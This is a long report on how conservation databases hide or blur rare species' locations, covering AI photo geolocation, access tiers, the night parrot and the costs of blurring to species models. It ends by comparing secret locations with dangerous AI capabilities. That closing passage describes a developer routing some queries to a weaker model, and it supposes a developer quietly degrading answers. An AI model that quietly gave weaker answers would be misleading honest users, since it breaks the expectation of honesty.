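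General-purpose models have since overtaken specialised ones on two widely used tests of locating photographs. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that programs had earned their older rankings partly by recognising the photographer. When they removed photographers who appeared in both the test and the reference images, the previous leader placed 47% of street images in the right country, down from 73%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, which did not use the reference images, then came first and second on both tests. A poacher therefore no longer needs specialised software to work out where a photograph was taken.

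The photographer effect may matter for wildlife too. If an observer hides one photograph but publishes hundreds of others with exact locations, a program could use them as clues to the hidden one, much as a person could use the dates. (This is an inference, because Jiang and colleagues did not test wildlife databases.)

Custodians most need to know whether AI can find a site when the public already knows which cell it is in, but none of these tests measures that. *Penguin colony georegistration using camera pose estimation and phototourism* (2024) comes closer. It shows that researchers can work out where tourists' photographs of penguin colonies belong on the ground without any location data from the camera. But a penguin colony is large and stands in open country, unlike an orchid in a wood. There seems to be no published test of current models on close-up photographs of sensitive species,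 or of how far an AI habitat model can narrow down a blurred cell. AI probably weakens blurring to some extent, especially where there are landmarks, but nobody can yet say how much.

Beery and Bondi suggest that custodians protect locations by pointing cameras away from landmarks and the horizon. *Is conservation AI ready?* (2026) warns that people may also give away a location by uploading a photograph to an outside AI service to identify the species. It recommends removing unnecessary metadata first and giving only as much location detail as the identification requires.

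### Saying what has changed

A blurred record should state that it is blurred, because a rounded coordinate looks like any other coordinate. Chapman tells custodians to give the precision of both the public version and the version they hold, along with the uncertainty in metres. The label for an imaginary orchid in southern England could look like this:

| Information | Custodian's record | Public copy |
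|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 51.2837, −1.1462 | 51.3, −1.1 |
| Uncertainty | 10 m | 6,600 m |
| Place | Name of the wood | "Removed to prevent collecting; researchers may ask for it" |
| Precision | 0.0001 degree | Rounded to 0.1 degree; held at 0.0001 |
| Review date | June 2029 | June 2029 |

A blurred location's uncertainty has to be large enough to include the true site. Chapman uses a measure called spatial fit, which divides the published area by the area of the original location. A score of 1 means nothing has changed, and a higher score means more coarsening. The score is zero if any of the original area lies outside the published one.

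Calflora's *Obscuring Plant Locations* shows how easily the stated error of a blurred location can be wrong. Calflora, a Californian plant database, moves a hidden record to the centre of a fixed cell, gives an error radius of 2,821 metres and marks the location quality as low. If the cells are quarters of the standard US Geological Survey map sheets, they measure roughly 7 by 5.5 km, so a plant in the corner would be about 4.4 km from the centre, outside the stated radius. Calflora also gives the accuracy as 2.5 million square metres, a tenth of the area of a circle with that radius.

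iNaturalist avoids this error by setting the uncertainty to the full diagonal of the cell, about 31 km at the equator. It needs such a large figure because the random point may be in one corner and the plant in the opposite one. If the site showed the centre of the cell, it could halve the uncertainty without revealing anything more. As it is, an analyst who draws the stated circle gets about 3,100 square kilometres for a plant that is somewhere within 490.

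The warning that a location is blurred only helps if people and software read it. In *Obscuration Cell Geodata*, someone working with iNaturalist's data called the blurred coordinates "misleadingly precise", and another user replied that GBIF displays their precision correctly. Both are right, because the coordinates have several decimals and the warning about their uncertainty is in a separate field. NatureServe, which assesses species' extinction risk, has a tool that can discard iNaturalist's blurred records if the user excludes any uncertainty above 20,000 metres. This works at every latitude because the cells are always about 22 km from north to south, but it fails if somebody has deleted the uncertainty column from the file.

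## Who gets the exact locations, and when?

Most people who look up a rare species can manage with a blurred location, but modellers and planners often need the exact one. Custodians therefore set up access tiers and have to decide who belongs in each, and when to let more people see the exact locations.

### Why consultants see more than staff

The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity, holds about 15 million species records in its internal database. *Sensitive Species Records UK Procedure* (Gurney, Dowse and Blain, 2025) sets out who may see them. The RSPB classes each record as open, sensitive or restricted, once for its own staff and volunteers and once for the public. In the table, "notes and names" means comments and the names of the place, the dataset and the observer.

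| User | Open record | Sensitive record | Restricted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the dataset | Full details | Full details | Full details |
| Privileged staff | Full details | Full details, except for two species | Nothing |
| Other staff and volunteers | Full details | Blurred location, no notes or names | Nothing |
| Public | Full details, with site outlines blurred to 1 km | Blurred location, no notes or names | Nothing |
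| Planning consultants | Exact grid reference, no notes or names | Exact grid reference for most species, no notes or names | Exact grid reference for most species, no notes or names |

The consultants work on planning applications and make almost all of the requests that the RSPB fulfils. They get exact grid references for most sensitive species, while an ordinary member of staff usually sees a square 10 km across. The RSPB bases access on what people do with the records, and it can protect a bird from a harmful development only if the people assessing the plans know where the bird is. It even gives consultants the 40 datasets that it expects to withhold from the public entirely, though they have to sign a contract in return.

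Five species are exceptions because they are very sensitive to disturbance and persecution: the hen harrier, golden eagle, white-tailed eagle, capercaillie and common crane. Consultants get these birds' locations to the nearest kilometre at best. Gurney and colleagues say this is precise enough for planning and gives some protection if a consultant passes the data on. If a kilometre is precise enough for planning, it isn't obvious why consultants need exact references for the other sensitive species. The rules are stricter for Montagu's harrier and the purple sandpiper. In the breeding season, even privileged staff see only a 100 km square, and consultants get nothing unless the RSPB's investigations staff agree.

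The grid lets the RSPB automate its responses to the most common kind of request. Staff still consider requests from researchers, government agencies, conservation partners and private individuals case by case.

### One request in Britain and one in Australia

The RSPB can apply one set of rules because it holds the records itself. The NBN Atlas pools records from many organisations, called data partners, and each partner controls access to its own. Suppose an ecologist wants the exact locations of a rare orchid. Following the atlas's instructions, she filters her search for blurred records that have a more precise version on the atlas. She lists the partners that supplied them, looks up their email addresses, and sends them all a completed request form.

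If a partner agrees, it gives her account access, but she can see the exact locations only by downloading the records as a spreadsheet, where they appear in extra columns. A blank cell in these columns can mean either that a partner refused her or that the record was never restricted. If six partners hold records of the orchid and four agree, the gaps on her map will reflect which partners agreed as well as where the orchid grows.

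Australian ecologists used to face the same chore of approaching each data holder directly, whether it was a state government, charity, researcher or company. These custodians withhold or restrict about 45% of the country's biodiversity data, according to the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC), which invests in shared research data systems. In 2020, Chapman thought Australia's states were still some way from agreeing on a consistent policy for sharing it.

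From February 2021 to March 2023, the Atlas of Living Australia then led a project that included every state and territory government. The project produced a national framework and the Restricted Access Species Data Service. The framework gives custodians common principles, standard methods of blurring and clauses for legal agreements, but it isn't legally binding. Atlas of Living Australia's *Launching the National Framework for the Sharing of Restricted Access Species Data* describes the service as a central point through which researchers and "other trusted data users" can approach all the participating custodians.

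With this service, the ecologist fills in one request, using fields that the partners agreed nationally. The request goes to several custodians at once, and she can track its progress. It also gets a DOI, a permanent identifier like those of journal articles, so other researchers can find out what data she used. But the service holds no data, and each custodian still makes its own decision. She may again get four approvals out of six, though with much less paperwork and a record of what happened to her request.

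By July 2025, the project's leaders, Tania Laity and Cam Slatyer, were running an international working group on a data standard for restricted records (Atlas of Living Australia, 2025). Such a standard could provide the dedicated fields for reasons and review dates that Chapman had found missing.

### Using the data without taking it away

Once a custodian sends someone a spreadsheet, little except the licence stops that person from copying it. The Australian project therefore built a workspace where people can use exact data without downloading it. ARDC's *Restricted Access Species Data Pathways From Decision Making to Research* presents this "secure data safe haven" as a proof of concept in which registered users log in with a password and can display, query and run models on restricted records. EcoCommons, one of the project's partners, has since built the feature into its online platform.

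Social scientists already had something similar. In *Looting Hoards of Gold and Poaching Spotted Owls*, Frank, Kriesberg and colleagues mention the data enclaves at ICPSR, an American social science data archive, where researchers can work with confidential records but not copy them.

A workspace makes it much harder to walk off with a whole database, but a user could still write down a few coordinates from the screen. The results may also give a site away, as a good habitat map could for the cave salamanders. A custodian would therefore have to check the maps that leave the workspace as well as the people who enter it, and neither of the ARDC's accounts mentions such a check. (The workspace resembles structured access to an AI model, though that comparison is an inference.)

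### Who decides that a user is genuine?

Chapman separates authentication, which establishes who a user is, from authorisation, which determines what they may see. Authentication is a solved problem, because any database can use an existing login system. Deciding which users are genuine is harder, and Chapman's guide offers no method for it.

The guide leaves the decision to the organisations that supply the data. An expert workshop for GBIF had concluded that GBIF should not identify, verify or authorise users itself, though it might offer guidance and a suitable login method. This seems sensible, since a local custodian is more likely to know who threatens a species, and laws differ between countries. The Australian Government Department of the Environment's *Sensitive Ecological Data* (2016) likewise states that decisions should be "made closest to source". But protection then varies with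 the supplier. iDigBio, an American database of museum specimens, publishes whatever it receives without trying to mask sensitive records.

Custodians mostly judge applicants by what they want the data for. In New South Wales, applicants must describe their project before they can get a licence, according to the state's environment department, NSW DCCEEW. Licensees are typically consultants, researchers, government agencies and others who can show a "bona fide need". They get full coordinates for species at medium to high risk, but usually only blurred ones for species at serious risk. Precise locations of sensitive species are also exempt from freedom of information requests, so a rejected applicant can't get them that way.

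*Biological Databases of South Australia* (2023), from the state's Department for Environment and Water, describes a similar procedure. Applicants specify the proposed use, the area and the species, and generally sign a licence. For some datasets, the department also needs the owner's written permission. eBird requires a separate request for sensitive species, with a description of the project. Audubon reports that eBird's team vets the scientists and conservationists who ask.

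A thief could make up a project. The two Australian states tell applicants what information to supply, but not how staff verify it. Once custodians release the data, they rely on the terms of use. For example, eBird forbids users to redistribute its data in the original format and requires explicit permission for commercial use. Such terms probably restrain a consultant or an academic, who has a reputation to lose, far better than they restrain someone using a false name.

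### Scientists would rather not be the gatekeepers

Frank and colleagues interviewed 22 archaeologists and 40 zoologists as part of a larger study of how researchers reuse data. Confidentiality came up in only 22 of the 62 interviews, so the preference for sharing with colleagues but not the public comes from a minority of the people they spoke to.

One zoologist, using spotted owl nests as an example, said that the public should not be able to search for the locations, but a scientist who emails to ask for the data should get it. This presumably works well in a small field where everybody knows each other, and less well when the email comes from a stranger.

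Many of those who wanted access controlled did not want to control it themselves. A zoologist said it was not their responsibility to police what others did with the data, and an archaeologist proposed to "pass the buck" to the repositories that store it. This reluctance complicates GBIF's approach of leaving the decision to its data suppliers. Those suppliers are often museums, which may have accepted the specimens from zoologists who did not want to make the decision either. Frank and colleagues add that museums with tight budgets may struggle even to find the confidential records in their older collections.

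The interviewees also disagreed about whether secrecy works. One zoologist published locations, reasoning that a determined person would find the species anyway. An archaeologist agreed that serious looters would get the information somehow, but still thought it worth putting some obstacles in their way. Another archaeologist believed that sites were safer when people knew where they were.

### How often do custodians say no?

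None of the procedures and announcements described above includes the number of requests, the share refused, or the number of users who break the terms. There are a few figures on waiting times. South Australia tells applicants to allow two weeks and charges at least A$119 for staff time. eBird typically approves new requests for its ordinary dataset within seven days, but this dataset leaves out exact records of sensitive species.

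Gurney and colleagues mention breaches only as a "rare hypothetical case" in which somebody shares the RSPB's data with unauthorised people. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether these checks stop thieves or mainly delay researchers. A system that refuses nobody might have only honest applicants, or it might not be checking them. The Australian service could readily publish some numbers, since it already tracks each request.

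### Secrecy can bring in records

Hiding data from the public can give scientists more of it, because some people will only hand over a record if they trust the custodian to protect it. Before eBird introduced its sensitive list, many birdwatchers had been hiding their records of owls, grouse and other vulnerable birds, or leaving the birds off their checklists. eBird knew of thousands of individual birds missing from its research data as a result. Once it began blurring these species' locations automatically, observers could report the true locations without revealing them to the public.

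BirdLife Australia, which relies on volunteers, makes the same argument. Golo Maurer, who leads its citizen science programme, told the ARDC that restricting access to sensitive data "gives contributors the confidence" that their records won't put species at risk. The RSPB has 18 datasets that came on condition that only certain people could see or use them. A zoologist whom Frank and colleagues interviewed would give a museum the exact location of an endangered new species but ask it not to release the coordinates.

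It makes sense that people share more when they can do so in confidence, and the RSPB's 18 datasets show that some contributors insist on it. But eBird and BirdLife Australia were explaining their own policies, and neither said how many more records it received as a result. eBird could probably find out by comparing how often the same observers reported a sensitive species before and after it was added to the list, and doing the same for similar species that were never added.

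### Opening up the night parrot

Custodians can also widen access over time. For the night parrot, Tulloch and colleagues recommended hiding the location in 2013 and publishing it in 2018. Events between those years were less orderly than their table suggests.

In May 2013, John Young, a self-taught naturalist, photographed a living night parrot in western Queensland. Many people had given the species up as extinct over the previous century. Young showed his evidence to experts at a private viewing but refused to tell the government where the bird was. Leo Joseph, of the Australian National Wildlife Collection, and Allan Burbidge, a government scientist, wrote that some secrecy had merit for the time being. They worried about birdwatchers trampling a fragile site, interference with research, and the illegal bird trade.

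They also warned that secrecy can backfire. After the Mace Pagoda, a South African plant, was discovered in 1922, the people who knew its location kept it secret. In the 1960s, someone cleared the land for an orchard, unaware that the plant was there.

At first, almost as few people knew the parrot's location. Steve Murphy, an ecologist studying the bird with money from a mining company, agreed with Young to keep its location and call secret until the parrots were safe. According to Audubon's *A Naturalist With a Checkered Past Rediscovered a Long-lost Parrot*, even the federal government and the scientific committee overseeing the research did not know where the study site was. In October 2014, the two men found 28 feathers, possibly the remains of a nesting pair, with cat droppings nearby. They had confirmed only a few living birds, and nobody else could protect them.

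Murphy came to think the problem was that "everyone had been kept out". He arranged for a conservation group, Bush Heritage Australia, to buy the property. The group's staff now shoot and trap cats there and have fenced out the cattle. The site could not get proper protection until more people knew about it.

In January 2016, the Australian Government Department of the Environment used two older records as worked examples of how to handle location data. It suggested releasing a 1999 record from the Northern Territory unchanged, because the coordinates were already public. It suggested rounding the location of a 2006 record from a Queensland national park to a whole degree. The press had already discussed the park, but the record was not public.

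In May 2016, a journalist made the location public by naming the cattle station where Young had photographed the parrot, and defended the decision in Sunshine Coast Birds' *More Night Parrot Notes* (2016). The reserve was closed to the public, but the journalist pointed out that people could search similar habitat along public roads nearby. The authorities were still withholding recordings of the call, which made it harder to look for other parrots on land where mining might be destroying them. The journalist also thought official worries about disturbance were inconsistent with the helicopters and convoys that had brought selected reporters to the reserve.

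The head of BirdLife Australia shared a tweet calling the disclosure "terribly irresponsible". None of these accounts describes harm that followed, although the place is so remote that a trespasser might have gone unnoticed. The breach came through the press, so stricter database licences probably would not have prevented it. An alert reader might have guessed the area anyway, because the station was next to the park where a ranger found a dead night parrot in 2006.

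The researchers released the call in February 2017. Burbidge, by then chair of the Night Parrot Recovery Team, told Rykers (2017), in *Night parrot recordings released online for first time*, that the team had always intended to release it. The team had waited because people could play the recordings to disturb or poach the birds, and the playback could interfere with the researchers' own sound recorders. By 2017, the sites were "much more secure" and the basic research was done. The team had therefore tied the release to these changes instead of a fixed date. It kept one restriction, a ban on playing the call around the reserve.

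The next month, four birdwatchers found night parrots in Western Australia, about 1,200 miles away. Nigel Jackett, one of the four, told Toner (2017), for *A New Dawn for the Night Parrot*, that the recordings had confused the group more than they had helped, because the western birds sounded different. Tulloch and colleagues, however, credited the recordings for several finds.

Jackett credited the find to what the group had learned about the parrot's habitat from historical accounts, a state government team's unpublished sightings and the Martu, the traditional owners of land in the area. They worked out that the birds needed very old clumps of spinifex, a spiny desert grass, and found a parrot at the first such place they tried. Describing the habitat of a bird scattered thinly over a vast area can evidently help people find new populations without revealing a known one. The University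 of Sydney's *Should you share location data of threatened species?* (2018) notes that historical published data was also helping managers understand the parrot while its current sites stayed secret.

More information has come out since. In 2020, the reserve gained the same level of legal protection as a national park. In February 2025, *Snipers, recorders* (O'Malley, 2025), in the *Sydney Morning Herald*, reported that the reserve was about five hours' drive from Longreach. The reserve's ecologist, Nick Leseberg, now shares his research with land managers and Indigenous rangers. In Bush Heritage Australia's *Pullen Pullen's Night Parrot*, he explains that the western birds occupy a much larger area than the Queensland ones, so the species' future depends largely on the rangers there. Those rangers have been reporting the parrot's call since 2017, when the public could first hear it.

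## What does hiding locations cost science and conservation?

Researchers who can't get exact locations have to use blurred ones. This makes no difference for some purposes, but for others, such as predicting where else a rare frog could live, a blurred location can be worse than none because modelling software treats it as exact. Ecologists have measured this effect in several experiments. The harm to conservation, such as when a builder fills in a pond because nobody knew about the frogs, is much less well documented.

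### How a wrong point misleads a model

A species distribution model combines records of a species with maps of the environment, as Moudrý, Bazzichetto and colleagues (2024) explain in *Optimising occurrence data in species distribution models*. Suppose an ecologist has 100 records of a frog. For each one, the software uses the maps to look up the conditions at the recorded coordinates, such as elevation, annual rainfall and whether the land is wet. It does the same for many background points across the region. It then works out which conditions are more common at the frog's sites than in the region as a whole, and scores every square on the map by how well it matches them.

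If the coordinates are wrong, the software looks up the conditions in the wrong place, such as a wooded hillside or a car park instead of a pond. With enough of these errors, the frog may appear to tolerate almost any conditions. The damage depends on how much conditions change over distance. The average temperature on a plain may hardly differ 15 km away, but the direction a slope faces can change within 100 metres. Moudrý and colleagues therefore advise modellers to keep location errors small relative to the detail of their maps.

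Random errors in recorded locations don't necessarily cancel out. In *Species distribution models affected by positional uncertainty in species occurrences*, Gábor, Jetz and colleagues (2023) give the example of a species that lives only on mountaintops. Every direction from a summit leads downhill, so randomly moving the recorded locations always makes the species seem to live lower than it does. A fish in a valley river would seem to live higher than it does.

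### Three endangered animals in South Korea

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested iNaturalist's own blurring method in *Impact of obscured data on species distribution models*. They collected records of three endangered animals in South Korea: the gold-spotted pond frog, Reeves' turtle and a lizard called the Mongolia racerunner. They uploaded the records to iNaturalist, which replaced each location with a random point in one of its usual cells, each covering roughly 400 square kilometres in South Korea.

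Blurring the locations significantly changed the animals' apparent elevation range and habitat, as well as the environmental conditions that a model would use. Models that Koo and colleagues built from the blurred locations also predicted different ranges from those built from the unblurred ones. Only the locations differed between the two sets, so the blurring must have caused the changes.

They conclude that blurring can cause serious problems for models and may therefore harm the conservation of endangered species. The experiment is good evidence of the problems for models. Harm to conservation also depends on whether anyone uses such a model to decide what to protect, which a comparison of maps can't establish.

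Koo and colleagues also checked 170 peer-reviewed articles that had used iNaturalist records. Only four, about 2%, acknowledged that the site obscures some of its data. Koo and colleagues take this as a sign that most researchers don't know about the blurring. That is probably true of many researchers, but an article that doesn't mention blurring isn't necessarily wrong. A study of a common butterfly may have had hardly any blurred records, and some authors may have removed the blurred records without saying so. An unknown number of the other 166 articles contain errors because of blurring.

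### How much blurring can a model tolerate?

The Korean experiment blurred every record. Researchers who download data from GBIF usually get a mixture of blurred and precise records, because museums and other sources may supply precise records of the same species. Contreras Díaz, Nori and colleagues (2023) tested such mixtures in *Well-intentioned initiatives hinder understanding biodiversity conservation*. They modelled the climate needs of three amphibians in the Sierras Pampeanas Centrales, a mountainous part of Argentina. One species had a tiny range and another was widespread. They first used only precise records, then applied iNaturalist's blurring method to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of those records.

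Even when a quarter of the records were blurred, the lowest share tested, the models gave misleading estimates of where the amphibians live and what conditions they require. The result is weak evidence about the effect of blurring a few points among hundreds of precise ones. Mountains are also a hard test because the climate can change a lot within a single cell.

Hanberry (2025), of the US Forest Service, reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Clarifying Influences of Sampling Bias (Concentration) and Locational Errors (Uncertainties)*. Hanberry modelled 31 North American mammals and added various errors to the data. In the harshest test, Hanberry took 1,000 random points from within each species' known range and added the centres of 145 cities and administrative areas, chosen without regard to where the animals live. The resulting maps still had an average overlap of 0.96 with the originals,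 on a scale where 1 means identical and differences become noticeable below 0.8.

This doesn't contradict the Argentine result, because Hanberry gave the models a much easier task. The mammals were widespread, each had at least 1,000 records, and the models predicted climate suitability across a whole continent. Hanberry also kept the original points when adding false ones, whereas iNaturalist's blurring replaces the true location. In one test the false points were up to 35 km from real records, but the average distance was only 1.5 km. In an iNaturalist cell at the equator, the average distance between a true site and its random point is about 11.6 km, if the sites are spread evenly over the cell.

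Gábor and colleagues studied a wider range of conditions by inventing species, so they knew exactly where each one lived and why. They created 25 artificial landscapes, from patchy to smooth, and 25 species, from specialized to tolerant. They sampled 20, 100, 300 or 1,000 locations for each and shifted these in random directions by varying amounts. They also invented three species for a map of Spain, whose locations depended only on elevation and slope direction. The models for Spain included three irrelevant variables, to test whether they would still identify the two that mattered. The researchers ran 12,560 combinations 50 times each, producing over 628,000 models.

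Location errors worsened the models' predictions in every scenario. They did much less damage to estimates of which conditions matter and how a species responds to them, especially where conditions changed gradually. A modeller with imprecise records might therefore correctly conclude that a bird prefers high ground but draw a poor map of where to find it. Conservationists often need such maps, and Gábor and colleagues expect greater consequences for people who use them to set priorities or monitor wildlife. They moved points in random directions instead of using iNaturalist's fixed cells, so their results apply to imprecise locations in general.

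Modellers may not be able to solve the problem by collecting more records. Moudrý and colleagues suggest that inaccurate data may require a larger sample, but Gábor and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment, also led by Gábor, in which larger samples did not reduce the damage. In another study that Gábor led, dividing the map into bigger squares to match the imprecise records did not help either.

### When is a rough location good enough?

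Blurred records are still useful for many purposes. In *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, who include iNaturalist staff, advise that imprecise records may be fine for summarising which species occur in a state, province or county. They are often unsuitable for working out what habitat a species prefers, or whether it lives in a small city park. Any study of patterns finer than about a kilometre needs special care even without deliberate blurring, because about 10% of iNaturalist's best-quality records already have an uncertainty of more than 500 metres.

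Even a list of records by county can be wrong, depending on how a researcher gets the data. In *Is iNat Actually Helping Scientists?*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, a user reported that an American state herpetologist (a specialist in reptiles and amphibians) had complained that animals with hidden locations sometimes appeared in the wrong county. Another user replied that iNaturalist lists these records under their true county. Both can be right, because a county search on iNaturalist uses the true location, but someone who downloads the public coordinates and maps them may put an animal in the wrong county.

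For more detailed work, the simplest solution is to discard every record whose stated uncertainty is above some limit. The limit has to be low enough to catch the blurred records, but a mistake in the guidelines could lead someone to set it too high. The guidelines state that iNaturalist's cells get larger towards the poles. They actually get smaller, so the stated uncertainty of a blurred record normally falls from about 31 km at the equator to 28 km in South Korea and 25 km in Oslo. A researcher who discarded only records above 30 km would keep nearly all the blurred points from Europe and the United States. In *Obscured data exported to GBIF*, a forum user who checked the records of bog turtles, a North American species, found a stated uncertainty of around 28 km.

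Researchers also have to decide what to do with records that leave the location uncertainty blank. Callaghan and colleagues point out that these locations may be quite accurate, since a blank means only that the information is missing.

The effect of discarding imprecise records depends on the species. Hanberry used only records with an uncertainty below 1 km, 94% of which came from iNaturalist, and still had between 1,061 and 31,115 records for each mammal. For a species whose locations iNaturalist hides everywhere, the same limit would remove all of the site's public records. This could be a serious loss, because Contreras Díaz and colleagues found that most of GBIF's records of threatened vertebrates since 2011 came from iNaturalist. The remaining records may be mainly old museum specimens, which show where the species used to live.

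Models can sometimes work with few records. Moudrý and colleagues report that studies typically put the minimum for a useful model at 50 to 150 records, although a species with narrow requirements may need fewer. Predictions generally keep improving until there are several hundred records. But discarding records can distort the results. Gábor and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Smith and colleagues, who found that discarding all but the accurate records made species' ranges look much smaller and exaggerated their exposure to climate change.

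Researchers can use an imprecise record without treating it as a point. Callaghan and colleagues suggest drawing a circle around it as wide as its uncertainty, then checking whether the circle overlaps the area of interest. In *A Neighborhood Approach for Using Remotely Sensed Data to Estimate Current Ranges*, Johnson, Pinilla-Buitrago and Anderson (2025) recalculate the habitat map so that each small square describes a larger area around it. A modeller can then measure how much forest is near a record instead of checking for forest at one exact spot. They tried this on a threatened forest rodent. The method probably works better for ordinary location errors than for a cell 22 km across, which may contain forest, farmland and a town.

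### Mistakes about extinction risk

Blurred locations can also distort official assessments of extinction risk, which increasingly draw on public records. In February 2023, an ecology professor told a Canadian parliamentary committee that about 10% or 15% of recent status reports had used iNaturalist data (openparliament.ca, 2023). The professor added that people often look at iNaturalist first when deciding whether a species might be threatened.

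The IUCN measures a species' range in two ways, which Gallagher, Roger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Incorporating citizen science into IUCN Red List assessments*. Assessors can draw a boundary around all the known sites, or divide the map into squares of 2 by 2 km and count how many the species occupies. Blurring can affect both. Suppose ten people report the same frogs at one pond near the equator. The frogs occupy one square, or 4 square kilometres, but iNaturalist places each report at its own random point within a cell containing more than 120 of these squares. The ten points would probably fall in nine or ten squares, so the frogs would seem to occupy up to 40 square kilometres.

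A database can also receive the same record from more than one custodian and show it as several false points. Gallagher and colleagues note that hiding the observer's name makes this worse, because researchers could have used the name to identify the duplicates.

A record with a blurred location can make a species seem safer than it is. Gallagher and colleagues say assessors may have to discard such imprecise records. The species' range may then look too small, or there may be too little information to assess the species at all. Tulloch and colleagues also warn that withholding records can make a species seem rarer than it is.

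Assessors can partly guard against this by checking how often people record other species in the same area. In 2019, they did so for 19 Australian fungi. Volunteers had recorded so many other fungi nearby that the lack of records for some species was evidence that they were rare. Without this comparison, most of the 19 would have counted as data deficient. The comparison becomes less reliable if custodians have hidden some of the records.

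### Wasted surveys and destroyed sites

Getting hidden locations also takes up researchers' time. The herpetologist in the forum discussion complained about having to track down each observer to get a location. Others suggested setting up an iNaturalist project whose members agree to share their hidden coordinates with its managers. But another user pointed out that most people won't join such a project, so the researchers running it would miss many records.

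If researchers can't get existing records, they may pay for a new survey of a site that someone else has already searched. Tulloch and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of secrecy, along with builders unknowingly destroying places where threatened species live. They give no figures for how often either happens. The Mace Pagoda, the South African plant whose secret site became an orchard, is an example of the second. But it is a single case from the 1960s, and the evidence that secrecy leads to the destruction of sites is at least as anecdotal as the evidence that publication helps poachers.

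Planners can also mistake hidden records for an absence of wildlife. Callaghan and colleagues cite a review of environmental impact reports that found 28 cases where somebody had used a lack of iNaturalist records as evidence that a species was absent. This is poor reasoning even when all the data is public, because people may not have looked. It is worse for a hidden species, since a search of a small building site uses the blurred locations and may miss a plant that someone has photographed there. The guidelines don't specify how many of the 28 cases involved hidden species, so it is plausible, but not documented, that blurring has misled planners this way.

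Delays may matter most in an emergency. After Australia's bushfires of 2019 and 2020, records from FrogID, a project in which volunteers record frog calls on their phones, helped assessors judge the damage. The assessors used records from burned and unburned places to infer that the sphagnum frog had declined, and in 2023 it was listed as vulnerable under Australian law. Records of Davies' tree frog from seven sites that had burned lightly or moderately helped to get that species listed as vulnerable too. Gallagher and colleagues consider it critical that FrogID's records were in the datasets the government used to make decisions.

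Many other Australian records were harder to get. The national service for requesting restricted data did not yet exist during the fires, so ecologists had to approach each data holder separately. There seems to be no published study of how often restricted data delayed anyone, or of what was lost as a result.

### What publicity did for the coelacanth

Keeping a location secret also forgoes the benefits that publicity might have brought. The most impressive example is the South African coelacanth, for which publicity led to marine protected areas and more than $6 million in government research funding. Tulloch and colleagues report that it also led to new fisheries management measures, and that the research programme benefited many other species in southern Africa.

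Disclosing where coelacanths live made sense because fishing crews who caught them by accident were a much greater threat than poachers. Authorities can hardly keep nets away from the coelacanths' caves if the crews don't know where the caves are.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to publishing the locations. The account rests on a personal communication from A. Paterson of the South African Institute for Aquatic Biodiversity, and there is no comparison case of a similar fish whose location stayed secret. Tulloch and colleagues complained that people who decide whether to publish never put numbers on the benefits. When Ryan and colleagues later asked for such numbers, they got rough estimates from seven people.

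### Is the blurring to blame, or the people who ignore it?

A defender of blurring could reply that much of the damage to models is avoidable. iNaturalist doesn't pass its false points off as real. GBIF's copy gives the larger uncertainty and has a separate field explaining that information has been withheld, so a careful researcher can find the blurred records and deal with them. If only four articles in 170 mention the issue, perhaps authors and reviewers need to read the labels. The remedy would be cheap. Callaghan and colleagues already ask authors to report how they treated obscured records and what limit on uncertainty they used. (An AI developer who quietly made a model's answers on dangerous subjects less accurate would also mislead honest users, and could reduce the harm by telling them. That is an inference from the ecological case.)

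The Argentine experiment suggests that this reply is right for some datasets and wrong for others. When a quarter of the records are blurred, a researcher who reads the labels can discard those records and build a model from the rest. If enough remain and they cover most of the range, the model should be reasonably good. When all the records are blurred, as in South Korea, discarding them leaves nothing, and the labels don't reveal the true locations.

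In a study of European snakes and climate change quoted in the forum discussion, Deschepper (2025) warned that blurred locations might have made the projections less accurate, particularly for vulnerable species. Deschepper could disclose this problem because the blurring was labelled, but could not recover the missing locations. Deschepper objected especially to iNaturalist's habit of hiding species' locations because of their IUCN status, which means that some of this data is lost without protecting any species.

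Koo and colleagues want databases to make it clearer when they have obscured a location, which would help researchers who use obscured locations by mistake. Contreras Díaz and colleagues accept that hiding locations will protect some species, but want iNaturalist to make it easier for credible researchers to get the exact locations. For species whose records are all hidden, easier access would help more than clearer labels.

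Researchers who have the exact locations could also publish the environmental conditions at each site, which would be more useful than a false point. *Reproducibility in ecology and evolution* points out that others can sometimes repeat an analysis using these conditions without the locations. For the Korean frog, that would mean publishing the elevation, rainfall and land cover at each pond but not the coordinates. A model built from this list would use the right conditions, but later researchers could not add any that had been left out. A detailed enough list might also match only one or two places on the map, so a custodian would need to check for that before releasing it.

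## Is a dangerous AI capability enough like a secret location?

Ecologists can publish much of a study without its locations, but virologists lose far more if they leave out their methods, as Lindenmayer and Scheele argued. A dangerous AI capability is more like the method. A model that can troubleshoot a virology experiment needs the same knowledge whether the user is making a vaccine or a weapon, so its developer can't simply delete the dangerous part. (This comparison is an inference.)

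The table compares a location and a capability on seven properties. The judgements in the last column are inferences too.

| Property | Secret location | Dangerous AI capability | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring | Custodians can publish a square of any size, and it remains true | Developers can refuse requests or give weaker answers, but can't measure what they have hidden | Partly |
| How long it stays secret | Sometimes decades | Often a year or so before others catch up | No |
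| Independent discovery | Someone has to search the ground or hear from a person who has | Any developer with enough money and skill can train a similar model | No |
| Custodians | Often several for one species | A few companies at first, many more later | Partly |
| Size of harm | One site or, at worst, one species | Possibly a great many people, anywhere | No |
| Defenders' needs | Planners and wardens need the exact place | Security and medical researchers need the full capability | Yes |
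| Undoing release | Nobody can recall a published location | Developers can close an account but can't recall open weights | Only for open weights |

A dangerous AI capability is most like a secret location in that defenders need the same information that custodians are hiding from attackers. The two differ most in how long secrecy can last and how much harm can result if it fails.

### Can a developer blur a capability?

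The AI developer Anthropic has tried something a little like coarsening. When it launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it added safeguards that sent queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Users still got an answer, but from a less capable model, much as someone looking up an orchid's location gets a square on the map instead of a point.

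However, a custodian who publishes a grid square knows how many square kilometres a thief still has to search. Nobody has a similar measure of how much harder an attack becomes when an AI gives a weaker answer. The custodian also blurs the record once, while an AI developer's safeguards must assess every request and sometimes make mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

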